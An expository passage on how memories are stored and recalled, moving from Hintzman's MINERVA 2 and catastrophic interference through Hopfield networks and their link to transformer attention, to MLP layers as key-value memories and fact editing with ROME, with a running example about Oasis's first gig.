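Recall can blend memories even when they are stored separately, as Hintzman (1986) showed in *"Schema Abstraction" in a Multiple-Trace Memory Model*. In his model, MINERVA 2, every experience leaves its own trace, even if it repeats an earlier one. Each trace is a list of features with values of −1, 0 or +1. A cue contacts all the traces at once and activates each according to its similarity to the cue. The result, which Hintzman calls the echo, is the sum of all the traces, each weighted by its activation.

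Hintzman made up three categories, each with a name and a prototype of 13 features. He stored three examples of one category, six of another and nine of the third. Every example differed from its prototype in exactly four features, and he never stored the prototypes. When he cued the model with a category's name, the echo resembled that category's prototype. Their average correlation rose from 0.62 with three stored examples to 0.73 with six and 0.79 with nine. In one run with nine examples, the echo had the wrong sign on only one feature, so it was closer to the prototype than any stored example was.

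The model therefore recalled a typical category member that it had never stored, even though it kept a complete record of every example. Someone who saw only its output might easily conclude that it had stored a summary.

Hintzman found the same problem with a well-known result about forgetting. Over time, people get worse at classifying the examples they studied, but their performance on the prototype, which they never saw, holds up better. Psychologists had taken this as evidence that people store a prototype. MINERVA 2 shows the same pattern when three quarters of its stored features are erased. A studied example matches one trace perfectly while that trace is intact. The prototype is fairly similar to many traces, so it still has support after each of them has lost most of its detail.

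The algebra of the linear associator makes the general point. A system can keep every pair separately, compare the cue with each key, and add up the weighted values. Or it can add up all the outer products in advance and keep only the total:

$$\sum_n (k_n \cdot q)\, v_n = \Big(\sum_n v_n k_n^\top\Big) q .$$

The two sides are equal for every possible cue, so no test of what these systems recall could tell them apart. A system that outputs a blend of memories may therefore still store each one separately.

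Unlike the linear associator, MINERVA 2 cubes each similarity before adding, so an overlap of 0.3 becomes 0.027. In the example with five bands that started at another club, the wrong club's total falls from 1.5 to 0.135, well below the Boardwalk's. The model can cube each similarity because it computes them separately. A summed matrix could imitate this if its units stood for combinations of features, but Hintzman points out that the number of possible combinations grows exponentially with the number of features.

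Feeding the echo back in as a new cue makes recall even sharper. After three or four rounds, MINERVA 2 usually produces a nearly perfect copy of one of the stored category names, though occasionally it is the wrong name.

McClelland and Rumelhart objected that nobody had shown that people store experiences separately, and that separate storage seems to require unlimited space. They also pointed out that people learn more from practice that is spread out, which suggests that how much they learn depends on how much they have forgotten. An error-correcting network would behave this way, while models like Hintzman's store a new trace regardless of how much has been forgotten. This is a reasonable argument for error correction but weaker evidence about where the traces are. Hintzman could also explain several findings that models with a single combined trace had not yet reproduced. Whether people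 store experiences separately remained an open question.

### Catastrophic interference

In an artificial neural network, we know that memories share the same weights, and we can see what happens when new learning changes them. In the example with two bands, learning about the second band damaged what the network had learned about Oasis, so it had to learn about Oasis again. The damage was small because the overlap was only 0.3. With an overlap of 0.9, after the same two lessons, the Oasis cue returns $0.19\,v_1 + 0.9\,v_2$, which is mostly the other club.

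Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen showed in 1989 how bad this can get in larger networks. French's *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* compares their work with an earlier study in which people learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives, such as "dax" with "regal", and then learned new adjectives for the same syllables. They forgot the first pairs gradually, and could still recall more than half of them once they had learned the new ones well. When McCloskey and Cohen gave a network a similar task, it lost nearly all the old pairs before it got any of the new ones right. They found the same abrupt forgetting in a network that had thoroughly learned the 17 sums from 1 + 1 to 9 + 1 and from 1 + 2 to 1 + 9, and was then trained on other sums. Researchers call this catastrophic interference, or catastrophic forgetting.

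*Catastrophic Interference in Connectionist Networks* describes two ways to reduce this interference. One is to train the network beforehand on a large body of similar material. The other is to make the internal patterns for different items overlap less. But overlap also lets a network apply what it has learned about one thing to another, so removing it weakens that ability.

McClelland (1994), in *The Organization of Memory*, describes a network that David Rumelhart built in 1990. It learned simple facts about living things as triples, such as (robin, *can*, fly). Given a subject and a relation, the network had to activate every correct completion. Rumelhart went through the whole set of facts many times, making small changes to the weights after each one. By the end, similar things had similar internal patterns, so the pattern for an oak was close to that for a pine.

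Rumelhart then taught the network that a sparrow is a bird, an animal and a living thing, and nothing else about sparrows. The network formed a pattern for the sparrow close to those for the robin and the canary. When tested on the sparrow's other properties, its output indicated that a sparrow can fly and has wings, feathers and skin, but was unclear on whether it can sing and what colour it is.

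These correct answers are entirely reconstructed, since the network had never learned that sparrows have wings. It is uncertain about the sparrow's colour, which other birds predict poorly. The venue of a band's first gig is more like a sparrow's colour than its wings. A network can't work out that Oasis first played at the Boardwalk from what it has learned about other bands, unless it has also learned something about Oasis that points to the club.

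Penguins are harder to learn because they are birds that swim and can't fly. If the network trains only on the new facts about penguins, it learns them quickly but starts to give the same answers for other birds. If training mixes those facts with continued practice on the other animals and plants, the network learns about penguins much more slowly but with very little damage to what it already knew. This is the same remedy as alternating between Oasis and the other band.

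### A fast system and a slow one

People can't wait for hundreds of mixed repetitions to learn a stranger's name. In 1995 James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed that the brain solves this problem with two learning systems, an idea known as complementary learning systems. Kumaran, Hassabis and McClelland (2016) note in an update that the idea drew on earlier work by David Marr.

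The slow system is the neocortex. McClelland explains that each experience changes its connections only slightly, because large changes would let the peculiarities of single experiences obscure what many experiences have in common, and would also cause catastrophic interference. The fast system is the hippocampus and the area around it, where one experience can change connections a great deal. When someone meets a new person, the hippocampus binds together the face, the name and the place. Later, as in the model by Spens and Burgess, the neocortex gradually learns from replays of the meeting, mixed with other memories and new experiences.

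The best-known evidence comes from a patient called HM. To treat his epilepsy, the surgeon William Scoville removed the region containing the hippocampus on both sides of his brain. Afterwards HM had a normal IQ and vocabulary and could describe events from his early life. But if a new acquaintance left the room for a minute or two, HM did not recognise them when they came back. He also did not remember meeting Scoville before the operation. This fits the theory well, since his older memories would have had time to reach the neocortex and his recent ones would not.

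Other evidence comes from animals. Ronald Racine and colleagues found that repeated stimulation strengthens connections quickly in the hippocampus but only a little at a time in the neocortex. Matthew Wilson and Bruce McNaughton found that patterns of activity from earlier learning return during sleep. But recalling an established memory may sometimes make it fragile again, which would be a serious problem for the theory if it happened to everything in the neocortex. McClelland replies that several attempts to reproduce the effect have failed, and that it may be limited to fairly new memories.

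A language model without outside tools has no hippocampus-like memory that lasts from one conversation to the next. Its pretraining looks more like the slow system, since it makes many small changes to shared weights over a large mixture of text. If the comparison holds, the model should be good at learning what many texts have in common and worse at learning arbitrary facts that appear in only a few.

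In the theory, the hippocampus also stores memories as changes to connections that many memories share, rather than as separate records like those in MINERVA 2. It has less interference because only a small fraction of its neurons are active at any one time. Suppose there are 1,000 neurons and each memory activates a random 300 of them. Two memories will then have about 90 active neurons in common, an overlap of 0.3, as in the example with the two bands. If each memory activates only 10, the expected overlap falls to 0.01.

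When part of an experience recurs, such as the person's face, the connections in the hippocampus tend to bring back the rest of the pattern, and the hippocampus then restores the matching pattern in the neocortex. McClelland calls this reconstruction because the brain produces the pattern anew from its connections. But with an overlap of 0.01, each other memory contributes almost nothing to the result. The hippocampal part of the process is therefore very close to retrieval as defined here, although the neocortex may still add things that the person remembering already associates with the event.

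## Completing a pattern from part of it: Hopfield networks and attention

In 1982, the physicist John Hopfield showed how a network of simple units can recover a whole pattern from part of it, as the hippocampus does in the theory of complementary learning systems. Attention in transformers uses a formula that belongs to the same family of models.

### Finding a memory by its content

A content-addressable memory finds a stored item from part of its content, whereas an ordinary computer uses the item's address. *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities* (Hopfield, 1982) gives the example of a stored reference, "H. A. Kramers & G. H. Wannier Phys. Rev. 60, 252 (1941)". The input "& Wannier, (1941)" might be enough to retrieve the whole reference, and an ideal memory would also handle the misspelling "Vannier". *Modern Methods in Associative Memory*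 (Krotov, Hoover and colleagues, 2025) includes this ability to correct errors in its definition of associative memory.

How a system finds an item doesn't determine how much of the output it had stored. *An entropic associative memory* describes recall by content as constructive, in contrast to the "reproductive" recall of a computer that looks up an address. But the database of bands finds a row by part of its content, the band's name, and returns the club exactly. Hopfield's network also finds memories by content and can return them exactly.

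### Hopfield's network

The network has $N$ units, each with the value +1 or −1. (Hopfield used 1 and 0, but +1 and −1 are now standard and make the arithmetic simpler.) A memory is a pattern $\xi^\mu$ that gives a value to every unit. To store $p$ patterns, the network sets the weight between units $i$ and $j$ to

$$w_{ij} = \sum_{\mu=1}^{p} \xi_i^\mu \xi_j^\mu, \qquad w_{ii} = 0 .$$

This is Hebb's rule from the linear associator, except that each pattern is now both key and value. The weights are the same in both directions, and all the patterns share them.

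For recall, the units start at the values of the cue and then update one at a time, in random order. Each unit adds up its input from the others,

$$h_i = \sum_{j \neq i} w_{ij}\, s_j ,$$

where $s_j$ is the current value of unit $j$. It switches to +1 if the total is positive and to −1 if the total is negative. Recall ends when no unit changes any more.

Six units are enough for an example. Let the first four stand for a band's name and the last two for the club where it first played:

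| | Band | Club |
|---|---|---|
| Oasis at the Boardwalk | +1, +1, −1, −1 | +1, −1 |
| Another band at another club | +1, −1, +1, −1 | −1, +1 |

The weight between units 2 and 5 is $(1)(1) + (-1)(-1) = 2$. In the same way, unit 5 has weights of −2 to units 3 and 6, and unit 6 has a weight of 2 to unit 3 and weights of −2 to units 2 and 5. Units 1 and 4 have the same values for both bands, so their weights to the club units cancel to zero.

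Now give the network the name "Oasis" and let the club units start at the wrong club, −1 and +1. Hopfield suggests holding the known units fixed while the others adjust. Unit 5 receives

$$h_5 = (2)(1) + (-2)(-1) + (-2)(1) = 2$$

and switches to +1. Unit 6 then receives

$$h_6 = (-2)(1) + (2)(-1) + (-2)(1) = -6$$

and switches to −1. The club units now show the Boardwalk, and further updates change nothing. The network can also repair a misspelt name. If unit 2 starts at −1 and all the other units have their Oasis values, unit 2 receives an input of 6 and switches back to +1.

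A linear associator can't select one memory in this way. As Hopfield points out, a cue that is 60% one stored input and 40% another produces the same mixture of their outputs. In his network each unit takes one of two values, so the same cue will very probably bring back the first memory alone.

### Why recall always comes to a stop

Hopfield assigned each state of the network a number, called its energy by analogy with magnets in physics:

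$$E = -\tfrac{1}{2} \sum_{i \neq j} w_{ij}\, s_i s_j .$$

The energy is low when pairs of units with a positive weight between them have the same value, and pairs with a negative weight have opposite values. Suppose that unit $i$ flips from $s_i$ to $-s_i$. Only the terms that involve unit $i$ change. Together they equal $-s_i h_i$ before the flip and $+s_i h_i$ after it, so the change in energy is

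$$\Delta E = 2 s_i h_i .$$

A unit flips only when its value and its input have opposite signs, so $\Delta E$ is negative and every flip lowers the energy. The network therefore never returns to an earlier state, and since it has a finite number of states, it has to stop. In the Oasis example, the energy goes from 2 to −2 and then to −14.

Krotov and colleagues compare this process to a ball rolling downhill through a landscape. The cue determines where the ball starts. Each valley floor is a stable state, called an attractor, and its basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which the ball ends up there.

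The proof requires equal weights in both directions and updates that happen one at a time, as Dehghani (2026) explains in *Memory as an Energy Landscape*. If all the units update at once, the network may alternate between two states forever. The proof also doesn't guarantee that the network stops at the right memory, or at any memory. Hopfield stored five random patterns in 30 units and started the network from random states. About 85% of the runs ended in a stored pattern and about 5% very near one. The other 10% ended in stable states with no obvious meaning. When he started from a stored pattern with up to five units changed, the network reached the nearest pattern more than 90% of the time.

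Successful recall in this network has all four marks of retrieval, even though the network computes the missing values anew each time. The Oasis pattern makes its own specific contribution to the weights, and that contribution stays there between uses. Every cue in a basin leads to the same final state, so the cue only selects the pattern. The final state matches the stored pattern exactly.

### Too many memories, and memories of nothing

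Interference limits how many patterns the network can hold. If the network is in the state of pattern 1, unit $i$ receives

$$h_i = (N-1)\,\xi_i^1 + \sum_{\mu=2}^{p} \xi_i^\mu \sum_{j \neq i} \xi_j^\mu \xi_j^1 .$$

The first term is the signal, which keeps the unit at its correct value, and the rest is noise from the other patterns. If the patterns are random, each of the others adds a term with a random sign and a typical size of $\sqrt{N}$, so the total noise is about $\sqrt{pN}$. With ten patterns in 100 units, the signal is roughly three times the typical noise, and fewer than one unit in 1,000 receives input of the wrong sign.

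Units that flip make recall worse by adding noise to the input of all the others. Daniel Amit, Hanoch Gutfreund and Haim Sompolinsky took this feedback into account in the 1980s and found that recall breaks down at about 0.138 patterns per unit, or about 14 patterns in a network of 100 units. Hopfield had found a similar figure, 0.15, in simulations. Dehghani stresses that 0.138 applies to large networks that store random patterns by Hebb's rule, and that recall counts as successful even if a few units are wrong. Other learning rules can store up to one pattern per unit.

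Near this limit, some memories survive much better than others. With 15 patterns in 100 units, Hopfield found that about half came back with fewer than five errors, while the rest turned into something quite different. He then overloaded the network with 500 patterns, and none of them was stable. Yet he could still tell most of the time whether a pattern was among the 500, because units changed faster at first when the pattern was unfamiliar. The weights still held information about patterns that the network could no longer recall. (This resembles the "feelings of knowing" that people have about answers they can't produce, though the resemblance proves nothing about how people do it.)

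Even below the limit, the network has stable states that nobody stored, called spurious states. Take three random patterns and give each unit the value that at least two of them share. This blend disagrees with pattern 1 only where patterns 2 and 3 both outvote it, which happens for a quarter of the units. Three quarters agree, so the overlap, meaning the share that agree minus the share that disagree, is one half. The same is true for the other two patterns. Ignoring noise from any further patterns, each unit receives

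$$h_i \approx \frac{N}{2}\left(\xi_i^1 + \xi_i^2 + \xi_i^3\right),$$

which has the sign of the majority. Every unit already has that value, so the blend is stable. Its energy is higher than that of a real memory, but the network can't get from one to the other without going uphill.

A network that settles into such a blend has reconstructed a pattern from three memories that matches none of them, and it stays there as firmly as it would at a real memory. *The recent Physics and Chemistry Nobel Prizes* likens these false states to hallucinations. The opposite of every stored pattern is also stable, because reversing all the units leaves the energy unchanged.

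Similar memories can merge too. Hopfield stored eight patterns in 100 units and made one resemble another. When the two differed in 30 units, both were usually stable. When they differed in 20, the network usually kept them separate but altered them slightly. When they differed in 10, it often merged them into one. Such a network could also merge two bands with similar names and similar clubs.

Another of Hopfield's cases is very close to what Bartlett described. If the stored patterns have something in common, and a new pattern is stored using only some of its units, the network still produces values for all the units, filling in the missing ones from the average correlations among the other memories. This is reconstruction, as when a schema fills an empty slot with the usual value. The network uses the same update rule that recalled the Boardwalk exactly, and only the weights differ.

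### Making the best match count for more

The energy can also be written in terms of how well the current state matches each memory. Up to a constant, it is

$$E = -\tfrac{1}{2} \sum_\mu (\xi^\mu \cdot s)^2 .$$

Krotov and Hopfield (2016), in *Dense Associative Memory for Pattern Recognition*, trace the network's confusion to the square in this formula. When there are many memories, several of them contribute amounts of a similar size. Krotov and Hopfield replaced the square with a steeper function, such as a higher power:

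$$E = -\sum_\mu (\xi^\mu \cdot s)^n .$$

Their smallest example has three units, two for inputs and one for an output that should be +1 when the inputs differ and −1 when they are the same. The four correct combinations are the memories, so there are more memories than units. Suppose both inputs are +1. With the correct output, −1, the state's matches with the four memories are 3, −1, −1 and −1. With the wrong output, they are −3, 1, 1 and 1. The squares add up to 12 in both cases, so the classical network cannot distinguish the two outputs. The cubes add up to 24 for the correct output and −24 for the wrong one, so with $n = 3$ the correct output has the lower energy.

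In larger networks, the signal grows as $N^{n-1}$. The noise from $K$ random memories has a typical size of

$$\sqrt{(2n-3)!!\; K\, N^{n-1}},$$

where $(2n-3)!!$ is the product of the odd numbers up to $2n-3$. Keeping the ratio of the two constant allows $K$ to grow in proportion to $N^{n-1}$. If about 0.5% of units may be unstable, 100 units can hold roughly 14 patterns with $n = 2$, 470 with $n = 3$ and 9,300 with $n = 4$. With $n = 4$, each memory affects the updates roughly in proportion to the cube of its match, which is also how Hintzman's MINERVA 2 weights its traces.

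A dense memory reduces interference partly by giving up some of the sharing that makes superposed storage compact. The classical network adds all its memories into about $N^2$ weights and needs no more weights however many patterns it stores. A dense memory computes each match separately, as MINERVA 2 does. Dehghani notes that if it keeps every pattern explicitly, the number of parameters grows with the number of patterns. An enormous number of stable states therefore does not mean that the network has stored an enormous amount of arbitrary data in a fixed set of weights.

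The power also affects what each memory holds. Krotov and Hopfield trained dense networks to recognise handwritten digits, with 2,000 memories whose contents were learned in training. With low powers, each memory held a feature that many digits could share, and the network recognised a digit by combining several features. With high powers, the best-matching memory dominated, so one memory had to hold a whole digit as a prototype. Intermediate powers, which mixed features and prototypes, worked best.

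### From energy to attention

Mete Demircigil and colleagues replaced the power with an exponential in 2017, so that the number of patterns could grow exponentially with the number of units. Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020), in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*, then extended this model from units with two values to vectors of ordinary numbers. Let the stored patterns $x_1, \dots, x_K$ be the columns of a matrix $X$, and let $q$ be the current state, which starts as the cue. Leaving out constants, the energy is

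$$E(q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert q \rVert^2 - \frac{1}{\beta} \log \sum_{\mu} e^{\beta\, x_\mu \cdot q} .$$

The second term lowers the energy when $q$ matches a pattern well, and the first stops $q$ from growing without limit. The number $\beta$ controls how strongly the best match dominates. Differentiating gives

$$\nabla E(q) = q - \sum_\mu p_\mu x_\mu, \qquad p_\mu = \frac{e^{\beta\, x_\mu \cdot q}}{\sum_\nu e^{\beta\, x_\nu \cdot q}} .$$

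The function that turns the match scores into the weights $p_\mu$ is called softmax. Its outputs are positive and add up to 1. If $q$ takes a step of size 1 down the gradient, the old $q$ cancels out and leaves

$$q_{\text{new}} = X\,\mathrm{softmax}(\beta X^\top q) .$$

This step can't raise the energy either. Without its minus sign, the logarithmic term is convex, so it never falls below its tangent at the current $q$. Because the energy subtracts this term, replacing it with the tangent gives an upper bound on the energy. The bound equals the energy at $q$ and reaches its minimum at $q_{\text{new}}$, so the energy at $q_{\text{new}}$ is no higher than at $q$.

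Attention compares one token's query vector with the key vectors of the tokens it can draw on, and returns a weighted sum of their value vectors. For one query it computes

$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{q^\top K^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right) V ,$$

where the rows of $K$ and $V$ are the keys and values and $d_k$ is the length of a key. If keys and values are both the stored patterns and $\beta = 1/\sqrt{d_k}$, this is the same update written as a row instead of a column. It is also the key-value memory that Gershman and colleagues describe, with softmax exaggerating the difference between good and poor matches.

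### One formula that fetches or blends

Suppose three patterns match a cue with scores of 2, 1 and 0. $\beta$ determines how much of each pattern goes into the output.

| β | Weight for score 2 | Weight for score 1 | Weight for score 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 8 | over 0.999 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 |

At $\beta = 8$ the output is almost exactly the best-matching pattern. At $\beta = 1$ the other two patterns contribute a third of it, and at 0.1 it is close to a plain average. Scaling up the scores has the same effect as raising $\beta$, so scores of 16, 8 and 0 at $\beta = 1$ give the same weights as the last row. A transformer's $\beta$ depends only on the dimension of its keys, but training can scale up the scores by making the queries and keys larger.

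These results come from a single step. Ramsauer and colleagues show that if the network instead repeats the step until nothing changes, it can end at one of three kinds of fixed point. A pattern that differs enough from all the others has its own fixed point nearby. A group of patterns that resemble each other but differ from the rest can share a fixed point near their average. If no pattern stands out, there is one fixed point near the average of them all. So we can't tell from the rule alone whether a system retrieved one item or blended several in a given case.

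For well-separated patterns, one step typically gets very close to the right fixed point, and the error shrinks exponentially as the separation grows. Some error always remains, because softmax never gives a pattern a weight of exactly zero. *Sparse and Structured Hopfield Networks* (2024) replaces softmax with functions that can assign zero weight, which makes exact retrieval possible. The difference between near-exact and exact retrieval matters for determination only in principle, since an influence of one part in a million is hard to count as reconstruction.

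Ramsauer and colleagues also prove that the number of random patterns the network can store grows exponentially with the length of the vectors. But the guaranteed number can be small when the vectors are short. In one of their examples, with vectors of length 20, it is only about seven.

Ramsauer and colleagues examined attention in BERT, an early transformer language model from Google. For each attention head, they counted how many tokens it took to make up 90% of the total weight. Many heads in the lower layers averaged over more than half of the tokens in the text. In the middle layers, some heads spread their weight widely and others concentrated on a few tokens, while heads with a medium spread were most common in the last layers. Most heads therefore blended tokens, though the 90% cut-off is arbitrary, and a head that blends tokens in one text may pick out a single token in another.

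### Where the comparison stops

The patterns that attention searches come from the prompt. When a model reads "Where did Oasis play their first gig?", these patterns are vectors for "Where", "did", "Oasis" and the other tokens. None of them is a vector for the answer, the Boardwalk, so attention can't retrieve it from them, however sharp the softmax is.

Vural, Bietti and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Recall with Transformers Beyond Orthogonal Embeddings*, study a one-layer model that separates searching the prompt from recalling what is stored in the weights. Each input is a sequence of random tokens, one of which is marked. Attention has to pick out the marked token, and trained weights then have to produce its label, which is never in the input. The separation is less clear in a deep transformer, because earlier layers can add stored information to a token's vector, as in Beckmann's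 example of Michael Jordan. Attention can then deliver a stored fact, but only after another part of the network has recalled it.

The patterns in the formula don't have to come from a prompt. Ramsauer and colleagues also describe a layer whose patterns are weights, fixed after training, and suggest it as a replacement for an ordinary layer of units. That layer is much closer to researchers' description of MLP layers as key-value memories.

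The equivalence between attention and Hopfield networks is also limited. A transformer computes its queries, keys and values with separate trained matrices. Dehghani points out that when the values differ from the keys, the output is still a softmax look-up but not generally a step down the energy defined above. A transformer also adds the output to the residual stream instead of replacing the query with it, then passes the result to a layer with different weights. Krotov and colleagues contrast a transformer's fixed number of steps with an associative memory, which can keep updating until it settles. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) note in *How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?* that, for the same reason, exponential capacity results for a softmax step over fixed patterns don't describe trained transformers.

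### Testing and extending the link

*Gradient Boosting within a Single Attention Layer* (Sargolzaei, 2026) found that repeating a trained attention step until it converged reduced retrieval accuracy almost to chance, while the output of a single step still held useful information about the query. This suggests that attention is not meant to settle on one stored pattern, since repetition should improve a process that is. Accuracy falls because the output of each Hopfield step is a weighted average of the stored patterns, which removes any part of the query unrelated to them, and further steps bring different queries from the same basin to the same point. A content-addressable memory needs this convergence because its cue only has to select a pattern, but a transformer needs to keep what was particular about the query.

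Smart, Bietti and Sengupta (2025), in *In-context denoising with one-layer transformers*, show that stopping after one step can even be the best policy. They gave small models a set of clean sample vectors and one noisy vector, and trained them to work out what the noisy one had been before the noise. The samples came from a flat surface, a sphere or a set of clusters, which changed from prompt to prompt. The best possible estimate, in the sense of the smallest average squared error, turns out to be close to an attention-like average of the samples. The trained models learned to compute it, in effect taking one step on an energy landscape formed by the prompt. This gave better answers than returning the best-matching sample exactly. In the cases of the surface and the sphere, the right answer is generally a point that isn't among the samples, so a system that could only retrieve would be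 bound to miss it. (The venue of a gig is a different kind of target, since a point halfway between two clubs is no use to anyone.)

*Stochastic Attention via Langevin Dynamics on the Modern Hopfield Energy* (2026) adds random noise to each update, so the state keeps moving around the same energy landscape and produces new samples instead of settling on a stored pattern.

Other researchers have tried to describe more of the transformer in terms of energy. *On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer* (2025) treats standard attention as a limiting case of a more general Hopfield network, and derives from that network a new attention layer with an additional hidden state. *Revisiting Transformer Layer Parameterization Through Causal Energy Minimization* (2026) interprets both attention and MLP layers as single steps of energy minimization, but says that the connection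 to memory is unclear for part of this scheme. Each transformer layer also has its own weights, and according to *Transformers as Intrinsic Optimizers* (2025), a stack of different layers fits the idea of minimizing one shared energy less well than a single layer applied repeatedly. It is therefore safer to treat the Hopfield model as an account of one attention step than of a whole transformer.

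Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, apply associative memory to what a transformer stores in its weights. They trained transformers on 100,000 random sequences of 100 zeros and ones, which a model can only memorise because they contain no regularities. Halfway through training, they switched a one-layer model to a new set of sequences, and it forgot the old ones. When they restored the old MLP weights but kept the new attention weights, the hybrid predicted the old sequences better than chance.

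They also tested how well a simple classifier could identify the sequence the model was reading from its activations. The classifier was right more than 80% of the time when given the output of attention, even for sequences the model had never seen, but well under half the time when given the output of the MLP. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that attention identifies the sequence and passes this on as a cue, and that the MLP holds the memorised content. They modelled the MLP as a dense associative memory that receives its cue through a narrow channel representing attention, and this reproduced the faster learning of a second set of sequences.

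## Facts as look-up entries in transformer layers

Nguyen and colleagues concluded that the MLP holds the memorised content in their small transformers. Other researchers had proposed in 2020 that the MLP layers of language models work as a memory, and the strongest case for retrieval builds on that idea.

### Keys and values in an MLP layer

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, wrote the formula for an MLP layer, which they call a feed-forward layer, as

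$$\mathrm{FF}(x) = f(xK^\top)\,V .$$

Here $x$ is the vector for one token, written as a row. The weight matrices $K$ and $V$ and the function $f$ correspond to $W_{\text{up}}$, $W_{\text{down}}$ and $\sigma$ in the earlier formula. If $k_i$ and $v_i$ are the $i$-th rows of the two matrices, the formula becomes

$$\mathrm{FF}(x) = \sum_i f(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i .$$

This is much like the key-value memory of Gershman and colleagues, with a token's vector as the query. The keys and values here are weights, unlike those in attention, so they can supply a word that isn't in the question, such as "Boardwalk".

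One can read the formula as retrieving stored entries or as combining inputs, so Geva and colleagues looked at what the keys and values of a model held after training. The model had 16 layers with 4,096 keys each and was trained on Wikipedia articles. For each of 160 randomly chosen keys, they found the 25 training passages that matched it best and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every key. The passages for a key in the lower layers often ended in the same word, such as "substitutes", while those for a key in the upper layers more often shared a topic, such as television shows.

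The researchers converted each value into probabilities for the next word to find out what it contributes. One value in layer 15 favoured "part", and 92% of the 50 passages that best matched its key continued with that word, as in "owing in large part". Cases this clear were rare. Even in the upper layers, a value's top word matched the actual next word of its key's best-matching passage at most about 3.5% of the time, compared with 0.0004% for a random guess.

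The keys in these examples respond to phrases and topics, not to particular people or bands. The layer's output was also rarely a single value. A typical input activated between 10 and 50% of a layer's keys, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top word was not the top word of any of its values. A fact that depends on an MLP layer therefore probably depends on many units. A combination of units can still be specific to Oasis even if each unit also responds to other things. Researchers still describe MLP layers as key-value memories, for example in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025).

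### From "Beats Music" to "Apple"

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) followed facts through two whole models, GPT-2 XL and the larger GPT-J. Their main example is the prompt "Beats Music is owned by", which the model should complete with "Apple". They found that recall typically takes three steps and follows much the same route as in Beckmann's Michael Jordan example.

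In the first step, early MLPs add information about the subject to the residual stream at the last token of the subject's name. To measure this, Geva and colleagues turned the token's vector at each layer into a ranking of words and checked what share of the top 50, leaving out common words, appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. The share rose to nearly half in the later layers. Switching off early MLP layers in GPT-2 XL reduced it by about 88%, compared with less than 30% for switching off attention.

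Since a token can't draw on later ones, a model reading a sentence that begins with "Beats Music" adds the same set of associations to the name regardless of what follows.

In the second step, information about the relation, "is owned by", reaches the last position in the prompt, where the model predicts the next word. In the third, attention at that position extracts the requested attribute from the subject's vector. Geva and colleagues worked out this order by blocking attention from the last position to particular words, a few layers at a time. Blocking the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking the other words lowered it by 35 to 45%, and the effect was greatest in earlier layers.

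For 68% of the prompts given to GPT-2 XL, the top word in at least one attention layer's contribution was the model's final answer. On average, that answer had ranked only about 1,000th in the subject's vector, so attention was not simply copying the most prominent word. On this account, "Oasis" in our question would gather many associations, including Manchester, the Gallaghers and the Boardwalk, and "first gig" would bring out the Boardwalk. This would fit retrieval, which requires the cue to select content that the weights supply.

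Some of the associations were not specific to the subject. For Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, the top words in GPT-2 XL included "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok", which may come from what the model has learned about other places in the region. Both MLP layers and attention heads stored associations. In 30% of the cases where attention extracted the answer in GPT-2 XL, and 39% in GPT-J, the weights of an attention head linked the subject to the answer. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) describes other heads that promote answers that fit the relation regardless of the subject, so the final answer is a sum of different kinds of contributions.

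Another problem is that the three steps describe how the model arrives at correct answers, and some of those answers may be good guesses. Geva and colleagues used 1,209 prompts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly. These are almost certainly the completions that Saynova and colleagues re-examined and often attributed to shortcuts.

### Tracing a fact and rewriting it

The idea that a fact has a definite place in the network owes much to *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022). The paper introduced causal tracing, which runs a model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". In the first run, the model predicts "Seattle" as normal. The second run adds random noise to the embeddings of "Space Needle", which usually makes the model get the answer wrong. The third run keeps the same noise but restores the activations at one token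 and layer to their values from the first run. If the model then predicts "Seattle" again, those activations carried information that mattered for the answer.

Meng and colleagues did this for 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single vector, at the last token of the subject in layer 15, recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring only the MLP contributions at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. The researchers took this to mean that MLP layers in the middle of the network recall facts about a subject when the model reaches the end of its name.

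To test this, they changed facts by changing weights. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), treats the second matrix of one MLP layer as a linear associator. The key $k_*$ is the pattern of activations that the subject's last token produces just before this matrix. The value $v_*$ is an output that makes the model give the new answer. If $W$ is the old matrix, the new one is

$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*} .$$

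Multiplying $\hat{W}$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$. The matrix $C$ is the sum of the products $k k^\top$ for the other keys, estimated from Wikipedia text. It makes the change smaller in directions that many other keys share. If $C$ is the identity matrix and the key has length 1, the formula reduces to the delta rule with a step size of 1.

In the example of two bands whose keys do not overlap, $C$ is the identity matrix. To move Oasis's first gig to the other club, $(1,\ 1)$, we add the error, $(0,\ 2)$, times the key, $(0.6,\ 0.8)$:

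$$\hat{W} = \begin{pmatrix} 1.4 & 0.2 \\ 0.2 & -1.4 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1.2 & 1.6 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1.4 & 0.2 \\ 1.4 & 0.2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The cue for Oasis now returns $(1,\ 1)$, and the cue for the other band returns the same value as before. ROME makes this change in a single step when $C$ is computed from the two bands' keys. Training with the delta rule had to alternate between the bands to remove the interference caused by the keys' overlap of 0.3.

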